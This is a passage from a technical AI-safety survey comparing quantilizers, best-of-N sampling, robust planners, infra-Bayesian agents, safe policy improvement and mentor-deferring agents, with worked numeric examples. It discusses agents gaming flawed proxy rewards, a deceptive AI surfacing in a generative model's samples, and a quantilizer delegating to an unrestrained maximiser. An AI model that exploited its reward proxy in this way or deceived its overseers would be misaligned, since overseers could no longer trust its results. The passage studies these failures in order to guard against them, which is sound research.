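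The answer depends heavily on h. If h is below 1.5, the maximin robot crosses the bridge every day, and if h is above 7.5, it just copies its old software. The derivation replaces one unknown with another, because nobody has recorded the harm that h measures. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate this quantity and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

### When the proxy also leaves out benefits

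The proof requires harm to be non-negative, which means that the proxy may overrate an action but never underrate it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes the case without this condition, in which an action's true value is U plus an unknown term that averages at least −h under the base distribution.

| Limits on the unknown term | Best guarantee |
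|---|---|
| Harm unlimited, benefit limited | Quantilizer |
| Harm limited, benefit unlimited | Maximiser or imitator |
| Both unlimited | Imitator |

In the second case, the unknown term can never be worse than some −b. A quantilizer can suffer that full loss as easily as a maximiser, because all the hidden benefits may lie on actions the quantilizer has dropped. The quantilizer has then given up part of its score without reducing this loss.

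Even in the first case, hidden benefits are expensive. If they can be as large as b, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further

b × (1 − q)/q

which is 99b at q = 0.01. Ordinary human actions may have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad, that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could multiply the bad ones by 100 and lose all the good ones. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper recognises that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. They are therefore better suited to a narrow task, where the designer can list nearly everything good that might come of it.

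Carey also shows why a simple compromise between imitation and maximisation can fail. Suppose an agent scores each action by a weighted sum of its proxy utility and its similarity to human demonstrations, then takes the action with the highest score. If actions vary continuously, any single action has probability zero under the base distribution, so an agent that always takes the same action has an infinite density ratio relative to that distribution. The worst-case harm is therefore unbounded, however close the action is to human behaviour. Real harm is seldom confined to exactly one point of a continuum, so the objection is weaker in practice than in theory.

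### Ten thousand actions

The bound covers one decision. If one base action in a million does harm and q is 0.01, each of the quantilizer's actions can do harm with a probability of up to one in ten thousand. Over 10,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one harm can reach

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The base distribution has a chance of about 1% over the same number of actions. To keep the quantilizer's chance below 10%, the designer would have to raise q to about 0.1. Over a million actions, the base distribution's chance rises to 63%, and no value of q can guarantee a lower one.

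Harm that depends on a combination of actions can grow much faster. Suppose the canal bank collapses if the robot uses the path ten days in a row. Over the next ten days, the old software would do this with probability 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. The quantilizer with q = 0.4 would do it with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. That is about 9,500 times as likely, although the quantilizer is only 2.5 times as likely to use the path on any single day.

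An agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans. It ranks complete sequences of actions by their total score and samples one from the top fraction q, so the factor 1/q also applies to combinations of actions. The drawback is that long plans drawn at random have very similar totals. If each base action scores between 0 and 1, uniformly and independently, a plan of 10,000 actions scores about 5,000 on average. Quantilizing each action at q = 0.01 raises this to 9,950, while sampling from the top 1% of plans raises it only to about 5,077. With q fixed at 0.01, the agent therefore has to choose between a useful bound and a useful score.

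When harm in an MDP is a sum of penalties for the states the agent visits, a compromise is to limit how many times more often the new policy visits any state than the base policy does. This ratio takes the place of t in the derivation above, and linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time. The limit does not protect against harm that depends on the order of events, unless the designer adds the relevant history to the state. For the canal bank, a count of consecutive days on the path would be enough.

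### What the base distribution has to contain

A quantilizer also multiplies the probability of success by at most 1/q. If one base plan in a million solves the task, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it. Lowering q to one in a million could make success certain, but it could also make certain any harm that occurs in one base plan in a million. If a fraction g of base plans solve the task and a fraction h do harm, a quantilizer needs a q of g or less to succeed every time, so the lowest possible bound on its chance of harm is h/g. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people sometimes do well but are of little use for tasks they almost never manage.

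The obvious source for the base distribution is a model trained on human behaviour. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, describes prompting a language model for the plan of a good and capable person, sampling many such plans and keeping the best. The model may instead imitate someone who only believes they are good. As the search reaches rarer outputs, it may also find the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little, because whatever makes the system more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

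A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering, and were never meant to make generative models safer. This describes the bound fairly, but it means nearly all the safety has to come from the base distribution. The same commenter thought an unsafe training distribution was a bigger problem than the safety lost through filtering.

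Another commenter suggested feeding the system's outputs back into its training data, so that what counts as a fairly good plan improves over time. This would let the agent escape a form of lock-in by finding plans that were too rare at first. But each round of quantilizing can multiply the probability of harm by up to 1/q. After four rounds at q = 0.1, that probability could be up to 10,000 times the original. The gradual pace did not reassure Jermyn, who thought there could be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

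A quantilizer might also build an agent that is not a quantilizer, just as an agent that accepts any result above a threshold could reach that threshold by building a maximiser. MIRI argues that delegating to a maximiser may be a bizarre action under the base distribution, which would make a quantilizer unlikely to choose it. If people in the same position would build a maximiser once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. This gives some protection for a delivery robot, but much less for a system that imitates AI engineers, because building optimisers is part of their job. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions, and a single maximiser may be enough to cause serious harm.

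### Tests with faulty rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave an early analysis of quantilizers in Markov decision processes. In its model, the agent sees a false reward in a few corrupt states. A maximiser that finds a corrupt state with the highest observed reward will stay there for good. The paper's quantilizer explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ and stays in it.

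Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most m of the n states are corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states reach the threshold. With the best choice of δ, the average loss per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(m/n))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06, whereas a maximiser can lose almost 1. The bound requires many high-reward states and an agent that can stay in any state. A more general version of the agent doesn't need to be able to stay in any state, but its bound is often weak, and Everitt and colleagues call it unsuitable for practical use.

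They also ran the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the others were worth 0.1 each. Q-learning, a standard maximising method, earned an average true reward of 0.009. Quantilizers with three different thresholds earned between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from choosing among the five high-scoring tiles with equal probability. With only one goal tile, the quantilizers earned between 0.05 and 0.38, less than the 0.45 expected from choosing between the two high-scoring tiles with equal probability. Results varied widely between runs because the agent committed to one tile in each run.

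Carey's experiments used human demonstrations and three simulated games. In one, the task was to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Maximisers did badly on the true objective in all three games, and quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but larger values of q brought little improvement there, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One reason may be a shortage of data, since the pinball game had 380 demonstrations and the top 1% is therefore about four games. The abstract says quantilization outperforms the baselines, but it outperformed imitation only in the hopping task.

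### Best-of-N as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-N sampling, for which the previous section described a statistical test, makes no response more than N times as likely as the model itself does. It therefore obeys the same bound as a quantilizer, with N in place of 1/q:

expected harm under best-of-N ≤ N × expected harm at N = 1

Best-of-N sampling only approximates a quantilizer. A 0.01-quantilizer always returns something from the top 1%, but the best of 100 samples falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). On average, the best sample ranks about 1% from the top, compared with 0.5% for the quantilizer's output. Best-of-N therefore gets a lower proxy score for the same worst-case harm, as the optimality result implies.

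This helps to answer the objection that a quantilizer is just a maximiser with a very short output. Suppose a pseudo-random generator produces a fixed list of samples from the base distribution. One of the first few hundred entries is almost certainly in the top 1%, and its position can be written in 8 or 9 bits. In general, specifying an entry in the top fraction q takes log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant. A maximiser limited to that many bits of output can therefore match the quantilizer's proxy score, and few safety researchers would trust a powerful maximiser just because its output was short.

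But equal proxy scores do not mean equal harm. A maximiser that chooses from a few hundred base samples is performing best-of-N, so the bound above holds on average over possible lists. If it uses its 8 bits to choose from another list, such as one of short computer programs, it may pick something that the base distribution almost never produces, and no such bound applies. The objection is right that a few bits can be enough to do serious damage. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer can do such damage if the base distribution does it about once in a hundred times.

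Developers of language models often use a different restraint, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model:

KL(π‖B) = Σ_a π(a) × log( π(a)/B(a) )

A standard formula for the divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for N = 100, using natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula gives only an upper bound.

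A limit on KL divergence protects much less than a limit on the density ratio, because the divergence is an average. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one disastrous response from one in a billion to one in a hundred and otherwise copies the base model. The disaster becomes ten million times as likely, but the policy's KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.15. That is far below the divergence of best-of-100, which could make the disaster at most 100 times as likely.

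Maximising the average of U minus β times the divergence gives a policy in which

π(a) is proportional to B(a) × exp( U(a)/β )

If the proxy's scores span a range of 1, the density ratio is at most e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. So the penalty limits the ratio, but usually only loosely. The ratio is largest for the responses with the highest proxy scores, including any that exploit the proxy's errors.

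### Too much optimisation and too much restraint

Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its expected error on the chosen response is at most ε/√q for a quantilizer and at most about ε × √(N/2) for best-of-N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where best-of-N actually loses an amount proportional to ε × √N compared with the best policy. Quadrupling N can therefore double the loss, while the gain in rank from each extra sample shrinks.

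The damage can start at a fairly small N. In a simulation from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about N = 50, a less greedy selection rule earned roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N. At N = 50, best-of-N picks a response from that top 5% about 92% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would always do so. Quantilizers are meant for designers who don't know where the proxy is wrong, since a designer who did know could exclude the top 5%.

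Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect with a small language model on three sets of reasoning problems. They also tested a remedy they call caution. A second network learns to predict the scoring program's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are worse on unusual responses, and the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

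| Selection by | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Score and caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult tasks, the scoring program was so unreliable that ignoring it worked best. Maximin would also choose a large q in this situation. According to the text, accuracy with caution rises steadily with N on the school maths problems, but the table shows a small fall from the peak.

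Caution still chooses from N samples, so its worst-case bound is the same as that of best-of-N. Its advantage depends on the assumption that the scoring program's errors are mostly in unusual responses. If Nature could put the errors in typical responses instead, caution would not help.

Huang and colleagues had proposed a more general restraint that keeps the whole distribution of selected responses close to the base model, and its results don't get worse as N grows. Yu and colleagues call it overly conservative because it penalises all unusual responses equally, including better ones that the scoring program judges correctly. For most combinations of model and scorer, Huang's method had trouble beating ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The criticism carries some weight because Adam Block is an author of both papers.

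Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) studied a milder rule, soft best-of-N, in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. The rule draws one of the N samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be drawn. It reduced over-optimisation when the scoring program was weak. When the scoring program is accurate, there is less over-optimisation to prevent, and drawing lower-scoring samples mostly makes the output worse.

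Yu and colleagues also varied the weight given to caution on the school maths problems. At N = 512, accuracy was 71.2% with no caution, 76.0% at a weight of 0.4, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% with caution alone. Compared with the best setting, 0.8, accuracy was about 1 percentage point lower with caution alone and about 10 points lower with none. Caution helps on these problems because the model's typical answers are usually right. On a task where most typical answers are wrong and the correct one looks unusual, the same penalty would push the system towards wrong answers, and drawing more samples would not correct this.

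## The four designs on one worked problem

Each earlier example suited one design, so this section compares all four on the same problem. In every period, an agent chooses between a routine that yields 0.4 for certain and a joint project that yields 1 with an unknown probability p and otherwise 0. Joining is worthwhile if p is above 0.4. The true p is 0.8, so an agent that knew it would always join, and each period spent on the routine forgoes 0.4 on average.

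Each design also needs an input that the problem doesn't supply: an interval for p, a prior, a log of past trials or a base distribution. The verdicts depend on these inputs at least as much as on the decision rules.

### An interval for the robust planner

Suppose the designer tells the robust planner only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The worst-case value of joining is 0.3 and the routine yields 0.4, so the planner keeps to the routine. Joining some of the time doesn't help, because joining in a fraction x of periods gives a worst-case average of 0.4 − 0.1x. Joining to learn about p doesn't help either, for the same reason that the delivery robot never tried the bridge. In the worst case, p = 0.3, each period on the project yields 0.1 less than the routine. The planner therefore continues to forgo 0.4 a period.

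Only the lower end of the interval affects the planner's choice. The planner would make the same choice if the upper end were 0.5 or 1, and it would always join the project if the lower end were above 0.4. If the lower end is exactly 0.4, the two options tie, and the tie-breaker from Abate and colleagues picks the project, which is never worse than the routine and is better at every higher p.

Other decision rules lead to joining the project on the same information. The largest regret is 0.5 for the routine (at p = 0.9) and 0.1 for the project (at p = 0.3), so minimising the largest regret means joining. A Bayesian who considers every p in the interval equally likely expects 0.6 from joining.

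### A prior for the infra-Bayesian agent

The infra-Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. One has weight w and holds that p is at least 0.7 in every period. The other has weight 1 − w and holds that anything can happen on the project. The routine pays 0.4 under both. With a single round to play, joining scores 0.7w + 0 × (1 − w), so the agent joins if

0.7w > 0.4, or w > 4/7

which is about 0.57.

With H rounds to play, the agent can join on probation. It keeps track of how far its earnings on the project have fallen behind what the routine would have paid, and it returns to the routine for good as soon as one more failure would take the shortfall above 4. Ten failures in a row use up this allowance. No sequence of outcomes can cost more, even if Nature lets the project succeed for a while and then makes it fail. If p is at least 0.7, the agent gains at least 0.3 a round, so the plan beats the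 routine if

0.3wH > 4(1 − w)

At w = 0.1 this requires H to be above 120, and at w = 0.01 above 1,320.

The inequality assumes that the agent never abandons a good project through bad luck, but the chance of this is less than one in 20,000 when p is at least 0.7. It also ignores discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no final round, the same plan requires w to be above about 0.11, so w = 0.1 would be slightly too low. The allowance of ten failures is arbitrary. Allowing five would cut the required H to about 60 at w = 0.1, with a chance of just under 1% of abandoning a good project. An H above 120 is therefore enough to justify trying the project, but a better plan could justify it at a smaller H.

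The agent is guaranteed at least 0.4H − 4 in total. Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* points out that an agent with no real adversary does better than its guarantee. Here p is really 0.8, so the agent earns close to 0.8 a round. The regret measure used by Kosoy and Pathak would require only 0.7, the worst case under the more informative of the two true hypotheses.

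The agent joins only because it assigns weights to its hypotheses. If it combined them without weights, which Aryal and colleagues call a Knightian mixture, it would keep to the routine no matter how large H was, as the robust planner does.

### A log for safe policy improvement

For safe policy improvement the baseline is the routine. An agent that has only ever followed the routine has no records of the project, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a pilot. (Whether a pilot would be worth running is a separate question, for later.) If n independent trials have an average payoff of m, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence:

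p ≥ m − √( ln 20 / (2n) )

With an average of 0.8, the bound is 0.413 after ten trials and 0.392 after nine, so ten recorded trials are enough to justify joining and nine are not. Nine trials cannot average exactly 0.8, but eight successes out of nine would pass the test and seven would fail. When p is 0.8, ten trials produce eight or more successes only about 68% of the time. In the other cases, the operators keep the routine.

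Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it has to cover every distribution of payoffs between 0 and 1. If p were 0.4, eight or more successes in ten would happen about 1.2% of the time, well below the 5% that the test allows. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, found the same problem with a related bound, which made no errors in 100,000 simulated trials on skewed data, although it was allowed to be wrong 5% of the time.

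Thomas and colleagues also tried a t-test, which needs less data but assumes that the average follows a normal distribution. For eight successes in ten, it puts the lower bound at about 0.56. But after ten successes in ten, it would put the bound at 1, because the records don't vary. They call a method "semi-safe" if its guarantee rests on such a false but reasonable assumption. All their guarantees also assume that the future resembles the past. On a joint project, that assumption fails if the partners change.

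With the same ten trials, SPIBB would always join if its threshold N were ten or less. With a higher N it would never join, because the baseline never does.

The test based on Hoeffding's bound and the robust planner reach different decisions only because they start from different intervals for p. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) proves that when the baseline's behaviour is known exactly, maximising the worst-case gain over it is equivalent to maximising the worst-case return. This result applies here because the routine's return is known to be 0.4. A robust planner using the interval from the ten trials would join, and a safe learner given only the interval from 0.3 to 0.9 would keep the routine.

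When the baseline's payoff is also uncertain, the decision can depend on how the project is compared with it. Suppose both payoffs depend on demand, with the routine's payoff between 0.3 and 0.5 and the project's always 0.1 higher on average. A test that compares the project's lowest value, 0.4, with the routine's highest, 0.5, rejects the project, even though it is better at every level of demand. Petrik and colleagues observe that such a test may reject even the baseline as a replacement for itself. Comparing the project and the routine at the same level of demand shows an average gain of 0.1 whatever the demand.

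### A loophole for the quantilizer

The quantilizer protects against errors in the proxy, so its version of the problem needs such an error. Suppose a third action, a loophole, has a proxy score of 1.5 and a true value of −h. The proxy is right about the routine (0.4) and the project (0.8). In the base distribution, people follow the routine 90% of the time, join the project 9% of the time and use the loophole 1% of the time.

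| q | Routine | Project | Loophole | Average proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.447 | 0.432 − 0.01h |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.635 | 0.56 − 0.05h |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.72 − 0.1h |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.64 − 0.2h |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −h |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer beats the routine if 0.72 − 0.1h is above 0.4, that is, if h is below 3.2. A larger q doesn't raise this limit, because it only adds more of the routine and so shrinks the gain and the harm in the same proportion. A smaller q lowers the limit, to 1.2 at q = 0.05, even though the proxy score keeps rising as q falls. If h is above 3.2, always following the routine is better than any of these quantilizers, including the one that imitates people.

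The designer can calculate a floor without knowing that the loophole exists. The proxy overrates the loophole by 1.5 + h, which averages k = 0.01 × (1.5 + h) under the base distribution. If the designer knows k but not which actions the proxy overrates, the guaranteed value at q = 0.1 is

0.87 − 10k

This equals 0.72 − 0.1h, so here the quantilizer gets exactly what the bound guarantees. The floor is above 0.4 if k is below 0.047.

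According to *when to use quantilization*, quantilizing beats imitation when some fairly common actions do much better than the average one. The project, with its 9% share, is such an action. But whether quantilizing does better also depends on how rare the loophole is. In the comments on that essay, a reader applies the idea to teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and is warned that all of them might exploit the measure as far as they can. If people used the loophole 5% of the time and joined the project 5% of the time, the quantilizer's true value would be 0.4 − 0.5h, which is below the routine's for any positive h.

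The guarantee also requires an unbiased random draw. Diffractor and Vanessa object to the usual assumption that an agent has a source of random bits that nothing else in its environment can read or influence. If something could bias the draw, the quantilizer might use the loophole more often than one period in ten. Even with a fair draw, it has a 65% chance of using the loophole at least once in ten periods. Grand-Clément mentions healthcare as a field where random decisions can be hard to explain, and a policy designed to allow some chance of using a loophole would be even harder to explain.

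### Swapping the errors

The other three designs would fail to avoid the loophole if they treated the proxy as the true reward. A robust planner that is uncertain only about p would treat the loophole's payoff of 1.5 as certain and use the loophole in every period. Safe policy improvement would approve it after three records, because three payoffs of 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.5, give a lower bound of 0.44. The infra-Bayesian agent could also choose it. In Kosoy and Pathak's version of the theory, the reward is a known function of the outcome, so the agent is uncertain about what will happen but not about how good it is.

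The quantilizer has the opposite weakness, because it assumes the project's score of 0.8 is correct. If p were 0.3, the quantilizer's true value at q = 0.1 would be 0.27 − 0.1h, which is worse than the routine even if the loophole is harmless. The bound still holds, since the project's inflated score is just one more error in the proxy, but the value it guarantees is now too low to be useful. A robust planner with the interval from 0.3 to 0.9 would have avoided this loss.

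The table below therefore does not rank the designs, because they guard against different errors and start from different inputs. The robust planner looks more cautious than the safe learner partly because it has no trial data, while the safe learner starts with data from ten trials that someone else ran.

| Design | What it is unsure about | Floor | Main assumptions | Choice here | What would change the choice |
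|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust planner | The value of p within an interval | 0.4 a period | p lies between 0.3 and 0.9 | Routine | A lower end above 0.4 |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | Which hypotheses hold, and whatever they leave open | 0.4H − 4 in total | The routine stays available, and failed trials do no lasting damage | At w = 0.1, joins on probation if H is above 120 | A smaller w or fewer rounds |
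| Safe policy improvement | Whether a limited log shows a real gain | The routine's 0.4, with 95% confidence | Trials are independent, and p stays the same afterwards | Project, after ten trials averaging 0.8 | Fewer trials or a lower average |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | Where the proxy overrates actions | 0.87 − 10k, which here is 0.72 − 0.1h | The base distribution's average error is at most k, the proxy underrates nothing, and the draw is fair | Project 90% of the time, loophole 10% | A different q, proxy or base distribution |

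## Lost exploration and asking for help

The safe learner could use data from ten trials of the joint project that someone else had run. The robust planner has no trials and will never run one, so its worst-case value for the project stays at 0.3. More caution cannot change that value, so either the agent has to try something that looks bad in the worst case, or someone else has to try it first.

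### Optimistic and pessimistic bounds

Suppose an agent estimates p from its own trials. After n trials with an average payoff of m, it takes p to lie within a distance

w = √( ln 20 / (2n) )

of m, the same margin from Hoeffding's inequality as before. A pessimistic agent values the project at m − w and an optimistic one at m + w. Each then picks whichever looks better, the project or the routine.

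Suppose both agents try the project three times and succeed twice. The average is 0.67 and the margin is 0.71, so the data are consistent with every p from 0 to 1. The pessimistic agent returns to the routine, so its estimate never changes again. The optimistic agent keeps trying the project. If the project is bad, with p = 0.2, and the trials average 0.2, the optimistic estimate falls below 0.4 after 38 trials, with an average loss of 0.2 per trial compared with the routine.

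| True p | Loss of the optimistic agent | Loss of the pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Almost nothing | 0.4 a period, for ever |
| 0.2 | 7.6 in total | 0.6 in total |

If the project is good, the pessimistic agent needs only 20 periods on the routine to lose more than the optimistic agent could lose on the bad project. (Working algorithms let the margin grow slowly with time, so that a run of bad luck can't rule out a good option for ever.)

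Both rules have a guarantee when there are several options and every true value lies within its margin:

pessimistic choice: true value ≥ best true value − 2w(best option)

optimistic choice: true value ≥ best true value − 2w(chosen option)

Under the pessimistic rule, the chosen option is worth at least its lower bound. That bound is no lower than the best option's lower bound, which is at most 2w below the best option's true value. The same 2w limit holds for the optimistic rule, by a similar argument from the upper bounds.

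An agent that learns as it acts should therefore prefer optimism, because each mistake shrinks the margin in the second line. The margin in the first line shrinks only if the agent tries the best option, which a pessimistic agent may never do.

An agent learning from a fixed log can't collect more data to reduce its uncertainty, so optimism is dangerous. Suppose the log has 400 records of one option, with an average of 0.6, and three records of each of 20 others, each with a true success rate of 40%. At least one of the 20 has almost certainly succeeded two or three times, so an agent that picks the highest average will almost certainly pick a worse option. An optimistic agent, which picks the highest upper bound, also chooses wrongly, because even an option that failed all three times has an upper bound of 0.71, compared with 0.66 for the good one. A pessimistic agent, which picks the highest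 lower bound, chooses correctly, because the lower bound is 0.54 for the good option and at most 0.29 for the others. Methods such as SPIBB are cautious because they learn from a fixed log.

In 1994 Matthias Heger proposed a learning method that maximises the worst return an MDP can produce. Chris Gaskett's experiments in 2003 found such extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful, according to Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which cites a survey by García and Fernández (2015). Gaskett's milder alternative assumes that at each future step the worst action replaces the best one only with some probability.

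### Beliefs that nobody tests

Lock-in can be stable even among agents with unlimited data. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every agent does what is best given its beliefs, which fit everything it observes but can still be wrong about strategies it never uses. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) study how ambiguity aversion, a dislike of Knightian uncertainty, affects these equilibria.

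They consider large populations whose members meet at random and play the same game again and again. An agent that keeps to one strategy eventually knows what that strategy pays on average, but it may know nothing about the others. In their main example, an agent has three options:

- It can opt out for a certain payoff, say 1.2.
- It can play a low-stakes guessing game, which pays 2 if its choice of heads or tails matches the opponent's and 1 if not.
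- It can play a high-stakes version, which pays 4 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A Bayesian agent always expects at least 2 from the high-stakes game, because the side it considers more likely has a probability of at least one half. It therefore never opts out. It also doesn't stay in the low-stakes game, because it would find that it earns only 1.5 there. The only stable outcome is that everyone plays for high stakes.

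A maximin agent that has to pick heads or tails outright can stay with opting out, playing for low stakes or playing for high stakes. If it opts out, it learns nothing about its opponents, so any guess might always be wrong. The worst case is then 1 for low stakes and 0 for high stakes, both below the 1.2 it gets by opting out. If it plays for low stakes, its known average payoff is 1.5, while the worst case for high stakes is still 0.

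The general theorem covers every degree of ambiguity aversion between the Bayesian and maximin extremes. If agents observe their own payoffs, any self-confirming equilibrium remains one when the agents become more averse. This is because each agent knows the payoff of its current strategy, so aversion doesn't change the value of staying. With the same beliefs, more aversion can only lower the value of an untested strategy, so the beliefs that justified staying before still justify it.

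In another of their games, an agent can stop for a payoff of 1 or go on to a guessing game that pays 4 or 0. Under the beliefs least favourable to going on, the guessing game is worth

4 / 2^α

where α measures aversion and equals 1 for a Bayesian. That is 2 for the Bayesian but only 1 at α = 2. Below α = 2 nobody stops, while at 2 or above a population in which everyone stops is stable.

The theorem doesn't show that averse agents end up in worse equilibria, because the good ones also remain stable. Battigalli and colleagues only conjecture that averse agents stop experimenting sooner. Aversion makes no difference if an agent's observations don't depend on its own strategy, for instance because everyone publishes their results. If payoffs are also observable, every agent learns the payoff of each of its options, and the self-confirming equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria, in which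 each strategy is best against what the others actually do.

Randomising also helps, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose heads or tails in the high-stakes game has an expected payoff of 2 whatever the odds, and so has no reason to opt out. If agents observe their payoffs and can commit to such a draw, ambiguity aversion no longer affects which patterns of play are stable. The robust planner can still stay stuck in the routine, though, because random draws remove only the additional lock-in that ambiguity aversion creates. A Bayesian who is convinced that p is 0.3 also keeps to the routine and never sees evidence against that belief, so the routine is self-confirming even without ambiguity aversion.

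### Heaven or Hell

Optimism seems the obvious remedy for lost exploration when a bad trial does little harm, but in some problems the harm is permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes one called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

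Suppose Heaven pays 1 a step and Hell pays 0. If the agent takes the first action with probability x, its expected loss over T steps is

(1 − x)T if the first action leads to Heaven

xT if the second one does

The larger of the two is at least T/2. The agent cannot reduce it by learning, because only the irreversible step gives any information.

Adding a safe action that gives a reward of 0.6 per step and no information doesn't solve the problem. A maximin agent takes that action forever and always loses 0.4T compared with Heaven, while a bold agent loses either nothing or T. Without further assumptions, neither a bold nor a cautious agent can guarantee that its average loss shrinks over time. The trap bandit in the section on infra-Bayesian agents was milder because its runs continued after a catastrophe.

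Learning theorists usually assume away the problem of traps. They reset the agent at regular intervals, or require that it can always get back to where it was. Less obviously, they measure regret only from the state the agent has already reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell counts as a success because none of its remaining actions is better than another. Kosoy notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that algorithms that explore at random and do well on such measures eventually enter every trap they encounter.

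The agent therefore needs knowledge it can't safely gather itself. For any task a person can do, somebody already has that knowledge, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a formal specification. Kosoy argues that letting the agent ask for help is more attractive than trying to specify this knowledge formally.

### An agent that defers to its mentor

Cohen and Hutter combine worst-case planning with a mentor, who can be a person or an existing policy that is known to be safe. Their agent has a prior over a countable class of world-models, one of which is true. The world need not reset or return to earlier states, and what happens next can depend on the whole history. At each step the agent does the following:

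1. It ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a share β.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models. Call this value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what such a mentor would earn in such a world. Call this X.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. If X > Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

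Suppose an agent facing the joint project has four models:

| Model | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

At β = 0.85 the first two models are enough, so the project's worst case is 0.5 and the agent joins. At β = 0.95 the agent must also include the third model, which lowers the worst case to 0.1. The agent then prefers the routine, so Y = 0.4.

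If the agent is sure that its mentor would join, it now asks for help with probability

0.60 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.135

When the agent draws the model with p = 0.8, X exceeds Y by 0.4, and Z is less than 0.4 one time in five. When it draws the model with p = 0.5, X exceeds Y by only 0.1. The agent never asks a question when it draws either of the other two models.

If the mentor joins and the project succeeds, the probability of the model with p = 0.1 falls to about 1%. That model drops out of the set, and the agent joins without asking next time. If the project fails, the agent keeps to the routine but still asks for help about 9% of the time. The mentor can therefore still test an untried action, even though the agent's own policy would never do so.

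Cohen and Hutter prove three main results:

- **Performance:** in the long run, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
- **Independence:** the probability of asking for help tends to zero.
- **Respect for precedent:** take any event that has never happened and that a computer can detect within set limits of time and memory. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever causes this event before the mentor does tends to zero.

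The proof of the last result uses doomsday models. For any such event, the class includes a model that agrees with the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation can distinguish the two models before the event. If β is high enough, the doomsday model stays in the set, so any policy that causes the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor, and the designers don't need to know what the event is.

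The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the prior probability of the doomsday model. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to keep the risk at 1%. Letting the mentor choose every action for an initial period would help, because the evidence raises the probability of the true model and that of its doomsday version in the same proportion.

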